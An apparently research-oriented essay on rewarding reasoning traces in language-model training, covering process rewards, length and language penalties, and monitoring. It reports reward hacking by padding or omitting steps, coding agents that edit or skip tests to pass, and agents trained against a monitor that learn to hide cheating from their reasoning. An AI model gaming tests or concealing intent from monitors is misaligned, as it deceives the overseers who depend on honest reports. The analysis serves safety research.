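The best-known evidence for process reward models is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set of competition-style questions. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed annotators solutions that the current grader rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. They then used a model based on GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and had each grader choose one per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers.

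The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both. The grader trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of training data. Lightman and colleagues concluded that grading steps has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that step scores are good for picking a solution, but not what happens when a model learns to earn them.

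Selecting among candidate solutions can exploit a grader's mistakes only on the solutions already in the pool. On the easiest problems, the final-answer grader became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process reward model did not have this problem. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a grader because it makes wrong solutions that score highly more common, and the model can then produce variations on them.

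Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was correct but made none. In the first phase of the project, they extended solutions one step at a time, and many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable but neutral steps. The final scoring method counted neutral steps as positive. This made little difference when selecting solutions, where counting them as negative gave an accuracy of 77.4% instead of 78.2%. In training, however, it could give a model full marks for steps that make no progress, such as restating the question.

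### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Adding step scores together can train a model badly even if the grader scores individual steps well. A solution with five steps scoring 0.95 each totals 4.75, while one with ten steps scoring 0.9 each totals 9. Adding five obvious remarks scoring 0.99 each to the five-step solution raises its total to 9.7.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
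|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Five steps at 0.95, five remarks at 0.99 | 9.70 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Summing the scores ranks the solution with ten weaker steps far above the one with five stronger steps. Taking the minimum or the average ranks them correctly, but averaging still rewards the added remarks. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is correct. The product slightly penalises length, and it did about as well as the minimum in their selection experiments.

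Normalising the scores, as GRPO does, doesn't solve the problem, because a step then earns positive credit if it scores above the group's average, and an obvious remark usually will. Summing also weakens a safety argument for process rewards. Uesato and colleagues point out that if a grader judges each action on its own merits, the model has no incentive to influence later feedback. When a step also receives credit for all the scores that follow it, the model does have that incentive.

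*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a process reward led to severe reward hacking, in which the model learned to pad its solutions by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies limits the rewards for high-scoring steps. Another replaces each score with the difference between adjacent scores, so the intermediate scores cancel when added up, much as they do in the shaping theorem. More recently, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a worked example on a calculus problem that deducts 0.3 points when a model goes in circles without reaching the answer, because models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps.

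### The weakest step, and the missing one

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces a related failure through one training example. The model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. With summed scores, the thinking steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps had negative advantages. One of those solution steps had scored 0.90, but its advantage was negative because mistakes followed it. Training on such examples taught the model to think about the problem without solving it.

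Their alternative gives credit according to the worst step. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where r stands for the step scores. Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and later steps receive nothing. (The implementation uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores more weight.) In the same example, all nine steps became less likely, and the first wrong step had the largest negative advantage, at −0.32.

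Summing the step scores made training collapse almost immediately. With minimum credit, process rewards alone matched training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Results improved further when training also used checked final answers for a tenth of the problems. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, was trained this way and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

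But a model scored by the minimum could gain by leaving out the step it is least sure of, or by writing very little. Removing a step never lowers the minimum of the remaining scores, and removing the weakest step raises it. Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their solutions to one step or none. They link the one-step failure partly to how the training method calculated the usual result for comparison, and they changed that calculation to prevent it. For a monitor, an omitted step can be worse than padding, because a doubtful step is often the one most worth reading.

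### Conflicting results from recent training

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with five different rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, rather than a score from a learned grader, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the quality of the traces on 45 of them.

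| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% output | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Half process, half output | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% output | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Output only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |

The process reward raised accuracy by 10 points over the output reward, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated. The process reward also depended on the outcome to some extent, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer. Adding a small process component to the output reward lowered accuracy, which Palandye and colleagues interpret as a conflict between the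 two signals.

On the 45 problems, only 10 of the process-only model's traces were logically valid, against 18 of the output-only model's. The process-only traces also differed most from the reference solutions in length. They were often wordy, repeated steps and sometimes contradicted themselves. These findings conflict with the paper's abstract, which says that process rewards led to more valid steps and more suitable lengths. The results are only indicative, because there were so few problems and GPT-4o judged the error types. Still, they suggest that rewarding steps can improve the answers while making the trace as a whole less coherent.

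Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) had no success with process rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small Qwen models on two sets of artificial puzzles, one based on linear equations and the other on chains of logical implications. In half of the puzzles, the given facts were not enough to reach the conclusion, and the model had to recognise this. When trained on outcomes alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every equation puzzle, which scored 50% overall and 0% on the puzzles with solutions.

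None of the team's designs for rewarding reasoning gave the models a useful signal on either dataset, although step scores seem ideal here because they can reward partial progress when every attempt fails. The team divided traces into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps with another language model, by matching intermediate values to known ones, or with a measure of the model's uncertainty. They also tried separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer. The paper provides no figures for any of these designs. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts did help, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 99.3% of the equation puzzles with this method.

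Matching intermediate values is close to the method that worked for Palandye and colleagues, so a reliable reference is not enough by itself. The models' accuracy before training may explain part of the difference, because step scores can only reinforce good steps that a model already produces. The GSM8K model answered a third of its problems correctly before training, whereas the models in the puzzle study solved under 1% of the answerable equation puzzles.

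Using a learned grader also risks reward hacking. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes PAPO, a method whose developers found that training only on a process reward model's scores led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying those scores by the output reward brought only small and inconsistent gains. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to systematic flaws in graders, which models learn to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore proposes replacing the learned grader with a program that checks each step against explicit rules. This is practical only where developers can write such rules.

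### Rewarding reasoning only when the output succeeds

A trainer can also keep the learned grader but ignore it when the output is wrong, as in the earlier example where a tidy trace counted only if the tests passed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming, with a method they first called Posterior-GRPO and later renamed Consistency-Gated GRPO. The reward for each attempt is

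R = R_format + R_tests + 1[R_tests = 1] · R_reasoning

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout, and R_tests is 1 if the program passes every test. R_reasoning is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole trace. The bracketed term is a gate, equal to 1 when the program passes and 0 when it fails.

To train the grader, the team asked a larger model to write a piece of reasoning, then to produce improved and damaged versions that differed from it in factual accuracy, logical rigour (including redundant steps) or coherence. The grader learned to score the better version in each pair higher. On a separate set of 219 pairs, it chose the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

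Even with this modest grader, the gated reasoning reward improved results. The original model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 50.4% on a group of coding benchmarks. Training with only the format and test rewards raised this to 54.9%, and adding the gated reward raised it to 58.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the gated reward increased accuracy from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones, but left it at 9.7% on hard ones.

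The next table compares the gated reward with a plain sum for five hypothetical attempts. It leaves out the format point.

| Attempt | Reasoning score | Tests | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, working program | 0.9 | pass | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Polished reasoning, no program | 0.9 | fail | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sound reasoning, program with a missing import | 0.9 | fail | 0.9 | 0 |
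| Flawed reasoning, program that passes by luck | 0.3 | pass | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Polished reasoning, program that cheats the tests | 0.9 | pass | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Neither reward ranks a failure above a success. The gate matters most on problems where every attempt fails. With the plain sum, the rewards for those attempts would differ only by their reasoning scores, so the model could increase its reward by improving those scores without ever writing a working program. Fan and colleagues report that the plain sum is open to this kind of hacking. The gate prevents it by giving no reward for reasoning when the program fails.

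The drawback is that good reasoning followed by a trivial mistake earns nothing, and the model learns nothing about how to solve a problem from a group in which every program fails. This may be why there was no gain on the hard problems. By contrast, the calculus example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses the process score only when the answer is wrong (and is not a particular near miss), so that a model that almost never succeeds can still learn from partial progress.

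When every attempt passes, the gate has no effect and the learned grader alone determines the advantages. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a reward based only on tests would give no signal in such a group. But GRPO magnifies small differences. If four working programs have reasoning scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO then reinforces the highest-scoring trace more strongly than it would reinforce working code if half the attempts had failed. Any flaw in the grader, such as giving padded traces higher scores, can therefore still shape the traces of successful attempts.

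A gated reward can still favour a less reliable way of working, as the earlier comparison of messy and tidy traces showed. With this formula's weights, and ignoring the format point, a style with perfect reasoning scores would earn more reward on average than one with scores of zero if it succeeded more than half as often. Multiplying the reasoning score by 0.1 would reduce the largest possible loss of successes from half to about 9%.

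The gate also does not check that the program came from the reasoning. When Fan and colleagues built their set of 219 test pairs, they used GPT-4o and human reviewers to discard pairs whose code did not implement the stated plan, but the training reward includes no such check. A trace could describe one algorithm while the program uses another, and both would earn full marks if the description was sound and the program passed. Such a trace would be performative, and neither the tests nor the reasoning score would reveal it.

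The gate is also only as reliable as the output reward that opens it. Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive solutions with answers marked correct could make training collapse within five updates. In programming, code that cheats the tests opens the gate just as working code does. If the grader scores a trace that openly describes the cheat below one that presents the same code as a sound solution, training will favour the misleading trace, which is also harder for a monitor to catch.

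## Rewards for short, tidy or single-language traces

Rules that count words or check for tags give a model less to exploit than a learned grader does. But they score only the form of the trace, so a false step in fluent English gets the same language score as a valid one.

### Keeping the trace in one language

R1-Zero mixed languages because the model it grew from had learned from text in several, especially English and Chinese, and a reward for correct answers gave it no reason to stay in one. The problem was worst when the training prompts themselves came in several languages. The reward that DeepSeek added for R1 is a simple proportion:

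language reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

If the target language is English, a 500-word trace with 400 English words scores 0.8. *DeepSeek-R1* describes adding this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the trace earns a further amount equal to the fraction of it that is in English. A correct answer after an 80% English trace totals 1.8, and a wrong answer after an all-English trace totals 1, so the correct answer still scores higher. But as with the tidy traces earlier, training could favour a style that is less accurate on average, because moving from 80% to 100% English adds as much reward as a 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy.

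DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping its traces in one language. The traces stayed in one language with the reward but became steadily more mixed without it. The reward left accuracy on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy on coding, a loss DeepSeek accepted because people prefer traces they can read. The experiment does not show why accuracy fell. Switching languages may sometimes help the model reason, or the extra reward may have made the training signal noisier. Training for R1 itself began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which also helped keep its traces in one language.

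The French company Mistral used a weaker version for its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), early experiments produced text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The team translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier assigned the problem, the trace and the answer to the same language. It first removed code and mathematical notation so they wouldn't count as foreign words. A correct answer earned 0.9, so the bonus equaled the reward for about 11 percentage points of accuracy. Mistral reports that the model followed the user's language closely and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks.

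Of all the rewards on form, the reward for using a single language has the clearest benefit for a monitor, who cannot use a trace in an unfamiliar language. It also restricts the model's reasoning little, since almost any step that can be written in Chinese can be written in English.

### Checking for tags

Format rewards restrict the content of the reasoning even less. Magistral's responses had to contain exactly one pair of reasoning tags, followed by an answer in a set layout. A response that broke these rules scored 0 and was not graded further, while one that followed them earned 0.1 and was then checked for correctness. The rules mainly serve the output reward, by letting a program find the answer it needs to check.

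A model can pass a check for reasoning tags while writing almost nothing between them. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning to stop models from writing a perfunctory remark and going straight to the answer. That is roughly one sentence, and the rule doesn't require it to contribute to the answer. When a model can answer a question from memory, a minimum length may just produce a short performative trace.

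### How a length penalty works

Long traces cost money and time, so developers have a strong reason to shorten them. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe the penalty that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If n is the attempt's length in tokens, and n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, then

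λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) ÷ (n_max − n_min)

A correct attempt receives λ as its length reward. A wrong attempt receives λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise 0, so a model gains nothing from a short wrong answer. The total reward is the length reward times a weight β, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

Suppose the shortest attempt in a group has 1,000 tokens, the longest has 5,000, and β is set at 0.5 for illustration. A correct attempt of 1,000 tokens has λ = 0.5 and a total reward of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. A correct attempt of 4,000 tokens has λ = 0.5 − 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = −0.25 and a total reward of 0.875.

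| Attempt | Answer | Tokens | Length reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1,000 | +0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | correct | 4,000 | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| C | wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

For any β below 2, every correct attempt gets a higher reward than every wrong one. But a less accurate strategy can get a higher average reward. If long traces are always the longest in their group and are correct 90% of the time, their average reward is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Short traces that are always the shortest in their group get 1.25 when correct and 0 when wrong, so they average more than 0.65 if they are correct more than 52% of the time.

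The penalty also applies in full when attempts barely differ in length. If all the attempts are correct and run from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest still receives +0.5 and the longest −0.5. Magistral's penalty is 0 until a response nears the maximum length, then grows steadily to −0.1. Mistral also instructed the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" while thinking, which made its attempts more varied and improved exploration. The simplest penalty is truncation, which gives no reward to a response that exceeds a fixed limit and does not penalize length below that limit.

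### When the penalty costs accuracy

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a short derivation of why a fixed penalty stops the reasoning too soon. If Acc(L) is the accuracy at length L and each token costs λ (here a constant), training maximises

J(L) = Acc(L) − λL

The maximum is at the length where Acc′(L) = λ, where one more token raises accuracy by an amount equal to the per-token penalty. Accuracy is still rising with length at that point. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

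| Length (thousand tokens) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 87 | 87.5 |
| Less 4 points per thousand tokens | 46 | 62 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 63.5 |
| Less 8 points per thousand tokens | 42 | 54 | 56 | 53 | 47 | 39.5 |

The lower penalty favours traces of 4,000 tokens, which saves a third of the length and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Doubling the penalty saves half the length and lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. The effect is much worse on hard problems. If a problem takes 12,000 tokens for a 40% chance of success, even the lower penalty gives it a score of 40 − 48 = −8, so the model scores higher by giving up at once.

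Most of the published refinements are meant to avoid this. *Not All Tokens Matter* starts with a bonus for length and changes it to a penalty once accuracy stops improving. Moonshot trained without the penalty at first and phased it in later. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates each problem's difficulty from the model's success rate and penalises length less on hard problems. Another method, described in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), applies no penalty until the model reaches a target accuracy.

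Moonshot's results fit this difference between easy and hard problems. Its long-reasoning model scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. Its short-reasoning model scored 60.8% and 94.6%, a drop of about 17 points on AIME and under 2 on MATH-500. However, the penalty was only one of several techniques Moonshot used to make the short model.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a length penalty while keeping everything else fixed. At a strength of 1.0, the penalty competed with accuracy. Responses became much shorter, but the model improved little over its starting point because training went mostly into compression. Accuracy rose as the penalty weakened and then levelled off. The team chose 0.33, near the start of the plateau, where the penalty was close to harmless. Weakening it further made responses longer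 without improving accuracy.

Some of the accuracy losses that developers attribute to length penalties may come from other parts of the training. *DLER* (2025) reports that training a company's finished model on a small academic dataset often lowers its accuracy even without a length penalty, and that adding one makes the drop worse. With a better training recipe, plain truncation matched or beat more elaborate penalties on accuracy for the number of tokens used. I don't think this result justifies arbitrarily short limits, because a limit too short for the work has the same problem as any other length penalty.

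### What a shorter trace leaves out

Some of a long trace is repetition. A model may reach the right answer and then check it three more times, and removing these checks does little harm. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method that treats the shortest opening stretch of the trace that reaches the correct answer as necessary, and penalises only what follows. This could help a monitor, since text written after the model has settled on an answer is often performative. But the method protects only the text needed to reach the answer, which may not include a remark that explains the model's motives.

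*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested how shortening traces affects their faithfulness. The team trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using truncation, Moonshot's penalty, or a target length stated in the prompt. To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, first without its trace and then with it. The score is the gain in prediction accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. For example, if the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the score is 25%.

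Moonshot's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised this score from 29.8% to 33.1%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it shortened the traces by 75% and lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.0%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because the models became less consistent and not because the traces lost information.

On a diabetes task, for example, Olmo3-7B originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with a target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. Length pressure in mathematics may have interfered with decisions in medicine. However, the comparison is with the original models, so the mathematics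 training itself may account for part of the change. On a few other tasks, the models became more consistent.

The same study tested whether a monitor could detect when something in the prompt had influenced the answer. When the influence was the user's opinion, g-mean squared never fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. A trace can mention the user's politics in one sentence, and the shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user. The results were worse for medical questions that included a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. G-mean squared fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with a target of 512 tokens it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

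The short traces hid the cue in two ways. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue in its trace but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, so the monitor had no reason to suspect it. How much monitoring worsened depended more on how far training had compressed the traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces under the 512-token target than Qwen3-8B did under truncation, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

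A length rule can also lead a model to reason in a language other than the monitor's. The study cites an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted a long passage as only a few words.

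### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish more about these rewards than most other developers, but in varying detail. *Magistral* gives the size of every reward, and none depends on the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for its language reward and states that the harmlessness grader read the trace. DeepSeek also changed the style of the traces without a reward, by discarding those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code when it selected examples for a later stage of training.

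Filtering training examples can also affect what traces contain. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed example traces that showed guesswork or were inconsistent with the final answer. A model trained only on the remaining examples may guess less, or it may still guess without showing it in the trace. Alibaba does not say whether the graders in the last stage of Qwen3's training read the trace.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained specialist models for each level with different length penalties, then trained the released models to imitate them. Imitation can pass on the effects of a penalty to a model that was never trained with it directly. The description of the three levels does not give the formula or strength of the penalties. For tasks without checkable answers, a grader scores "policy trajectories" against a rubric, but that phrase does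 not make clear whether the grader sees the reasoning trace.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a model built for Arabic, is much clearer on this point. The model's graders read only the text after the closing reasoning tag, and the penalties for repetition, excess length and letters in the wrong script apply to that text. The trace's length is still constrained, because the whole response must fit within 16,384 tokens and a trace that uses them all leaves no room for an answer.

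## Penalising suspicious thoughts in a coding agent

Rewards for length, language and format don't depend on what a trace reveals about the model's intentions. A developer who finds "Let's hack" in a trace might want to penalise that thought directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI with a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs to complete a task. They first measured how well a monitor could detect one agent's cheating, then included a monitor's output in another agent's reward.

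### What the monitor caught

The first agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and it was still in training. It had to add features to a body of code so that all the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) would pass. It found two cheats that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip its checks.

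The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model prompted to look for this kind of cheating. Both cheats leave recognisable text in the code, so the team could find them with a text search and use the results to score the monitor.

| Monitor | What it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
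| GPT-4o | traces, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | traces, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision is the share of alarms that matched one of the two cheats. It understates the monitors' accuracy because alarms about the agent's other cheats count as false. In one task, for example, the agent decompiled a reference solution that the team had failed to remove.

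GPT-4o is a much weaker programmer than the agent it monitored, so its 95% score supports the idea that weaker models can oversee stronger ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, and its low scores may reflect difficulty following the instructions more than an inability to judge the traces. In the two misses that the paper prints, GPT-4o identified the cheat but excused it, in one case because the agent had also written some working code.

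The 95% figure applies only to two cheats that the team already knew how to find. Baker and colleagues report that reading traces worked less well against simpler tricks, such as special formatting that fools a learned grader.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

The second agent was a less advanced model working on the same kind of coding task. The team deliberately made cheating easy: the agent could edit the tests and the testing software, although it was instructed not to. The team counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test with the agent's edits to the tests in place but failed at least one after the team undid those edits. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but on inspection, the team found that editing the tests was the cheat agents learned most easily.

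In the baseline run, the agent was rewarded for passing the tests. It soon learned to change the tests, which was easier than fixing the code, and its rate of cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces had a recall close to 1.0, meaning that it flagged nearly every cheating attempt. The monitor did not change during training, and its recall rose because the agent stated more of its plans to cheat in the traces.

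In the other run, the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less. But it still cheated at a rate Baker and colleagues call significant, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero, so reading the trace caught almost none of the remaining cheating. A developer without the separate check on edited tests would have seen passing tests and almost no alarms.

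The comparison so far is slightly unfair to the baseline agent, which got no benefit from the monitor. The team therefore let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted attempts that were cheats began to rise quickly for the penalised agent but stayed low for the baseline. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the baseline agent's attempts. That is a poor result for a user who wants working code, but the developer can see from it that something is wrong. The penalised agent could always produce an attempt that the monitor accepted, so the developer would get no such warning.

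Cheating was easy to hide in this experiment, partly because editing a test takes little reasoning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheats this simple escaped detection only because the monitor did not read the agent's actions. They expect more complicated cheats to be harder to carry out without planning them in the trace, which is the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues. However, they expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

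Every task also gave the agent a chance to cheat, so the penalty applied often. That may explain why it did far more damage than the penalty Guan and colleagues later tested on three topics, which seems to have applied only rarely.

### Why honesty rises first

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), an essay on the experiment, explains the two phases by how hard each strategy is to find. Under a little pressure, the model learns to avoid detection by not cheating. Fooling the monitor earns more reward but is harder for the model to find, so it takes more training to appear.

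An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has three strategies. A cheat that it plans openly in the trace earns a reward of 0.2 after the penalty. An honest fix earns 0.6 on average, because some attempts fail the tests. A cheat that it doesn't mention in the trace earns 0.9, but at the start the agent almost never uses this strategy.

| Strategy | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
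|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly planned cheat | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.203 | −0.1015 |
| Honest fix | 0.6 | 0.49 | +0.197 | +0.0965 |
| Unannounced cheat | 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.497 | +0.0050 |

The mean reward is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.403, and each advantage is the strategy's reward minus this mean. The unannounced cheat has by far the largest advantage, but training can reinforce a strategy only when the agent tries it. The last column therefore multiplies each advantage by how often the agent tries that strategy, which gives the average push on it. The honest fix initially rises about 19 times as fast as the unannounced cheat (0.0965 ÷ 0.0050).

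In a simple model of training, each probability changes at exactly this rate:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which gives pᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(0) · exp(rᵢt)

Here pᵢ is the probability of strategy i, rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the current mean reward and t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. The last column of the next table assumes that the monitor flags all openly planned cheats but no unannounced ones.

| Training time | Openly planned cheat | Honest fix | Unannounced cheat | Share of cheating flagged |
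|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 98% |
| 5 | 11% | 81% | 7% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 70% | 29% | 4% |
| 15 | under 1% | 35% | 65% | under 1% |
| 20 | under 1% | 11% | 89% | under 1% |

Honest fixes gain most of what the openly planned cheat loses until about time 6, when they peak at 82%. The mean reward then passes 0.6, so honest fixes earn less than average and start to decline. The unannounced cheat overtakes them at about time 13. The alarm rate falls from start to finish, so it doesn't show this reversal.

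Without the penalty, both kinds of cheat would earn a reward of 0.9. Both would become more common while staying at their starting ratio of 50 to 1, so cheating would take over but the monitor would still flag 98% of it. This is roughly what happened to the baseline agent.

### Which numbers would have to change

A harsher penalty does not change the final result in this example. If the openly planned cheat earned −1 instead of 0.2, honest fixes would peak at 94% at about time 3, and the penalty would appear to be working very well. The unannounced cheat would still overtake honest fixes at time 13, because the penalty does not change the reward for either one (0.9 for the unannounced cheat and 0.6 for an honest fix).

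Honesty wins in the long run only if that gap is reversed. The developer could protect the tests so that editing them earns nothing, or the agent could become good enough at honest work to earn more than 0.9. A better monitor could also help. The penalty in the example is 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. If the monitor also flagged a fraction q of the unannounced cheats, their average reward would be

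0.9 − 0.7q

This is below 0.6 when q is more than about 43%. An action monitor that caught 60% of them, as GPT-4o did with the first agent, would lower the reward to 0.48 and make honesty the best of the three strategies. But that agent was not training against the monitor. A real agent has many ways to cheat, and training would favour those the monitor misses most often.

Making the unannounced cheat rarer at the start mostly delays the crossover. Reducing its initial probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the crossover from about time 13 to about time 28. However, the reward cannot reinforce a cheat that the agent never tries during training, so a short run may end before the second phase begins.

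A developer could also stop training at time 6, or penalise the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

pᵢ ∝ pᵢ(0) · exp(rᵢ ÷ β)

This matches the earlier formula with t = 1 ÷ β. A penalty of about 0.17 would therefore hold the agent near the peak of 82% honest fixes, while a penalty of 0.05 would leave it using the unannounced cheat 89% of the time. To choose between them, the developer would need to know how often the agent actually cheats. Baker and colleagues make the same point about stopping early. They could see when hidden cheating began only because they had built tasks with a separate check for it, which developers will often lack on complicated work.

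### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, meaning worse performance or higher costs, to keep traces useful for monitoring. In their experiment, the tax includes giving up the extra honest solutions that the penalty produced early in training.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, recommends against strong training pressure on the traces of advanced models and advises "extreme caution" with even light pressure. Because an unrestricted trace may contain material that breaks the developer's usage policies, OpenAI suggests showing users a version that a separate model has summarised or cleaned up, rather than training the original trace to be presentable.

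OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured one form of the tax. It compared a series of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of up to about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computing power per answer, and spending that extra power on longer reasoning in the larger model would have given slightly better performance. The researchers trained each model only once and measured performance only in mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

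Mowshowitz argues that developers should often be willing to pay, even for selfish reasons, because customers will pay much more for work they can trust. He compares one dependable employee with three who might cheat whenever the manager looks away. But he concedes that the dangers in 2025 were not yet serious enough to justify large increases in computing costs.

Mowshowitz's rule, which is stricter than OpenAI's, is to train only on the final output, and never on the method that produced it or the tool used to examine that method. This rules out even light pressure on traces, and it also applies to tools that read a network's internal activity. The reason is that each use of a tool in training makes it less reliable for finding out what the model is doing.

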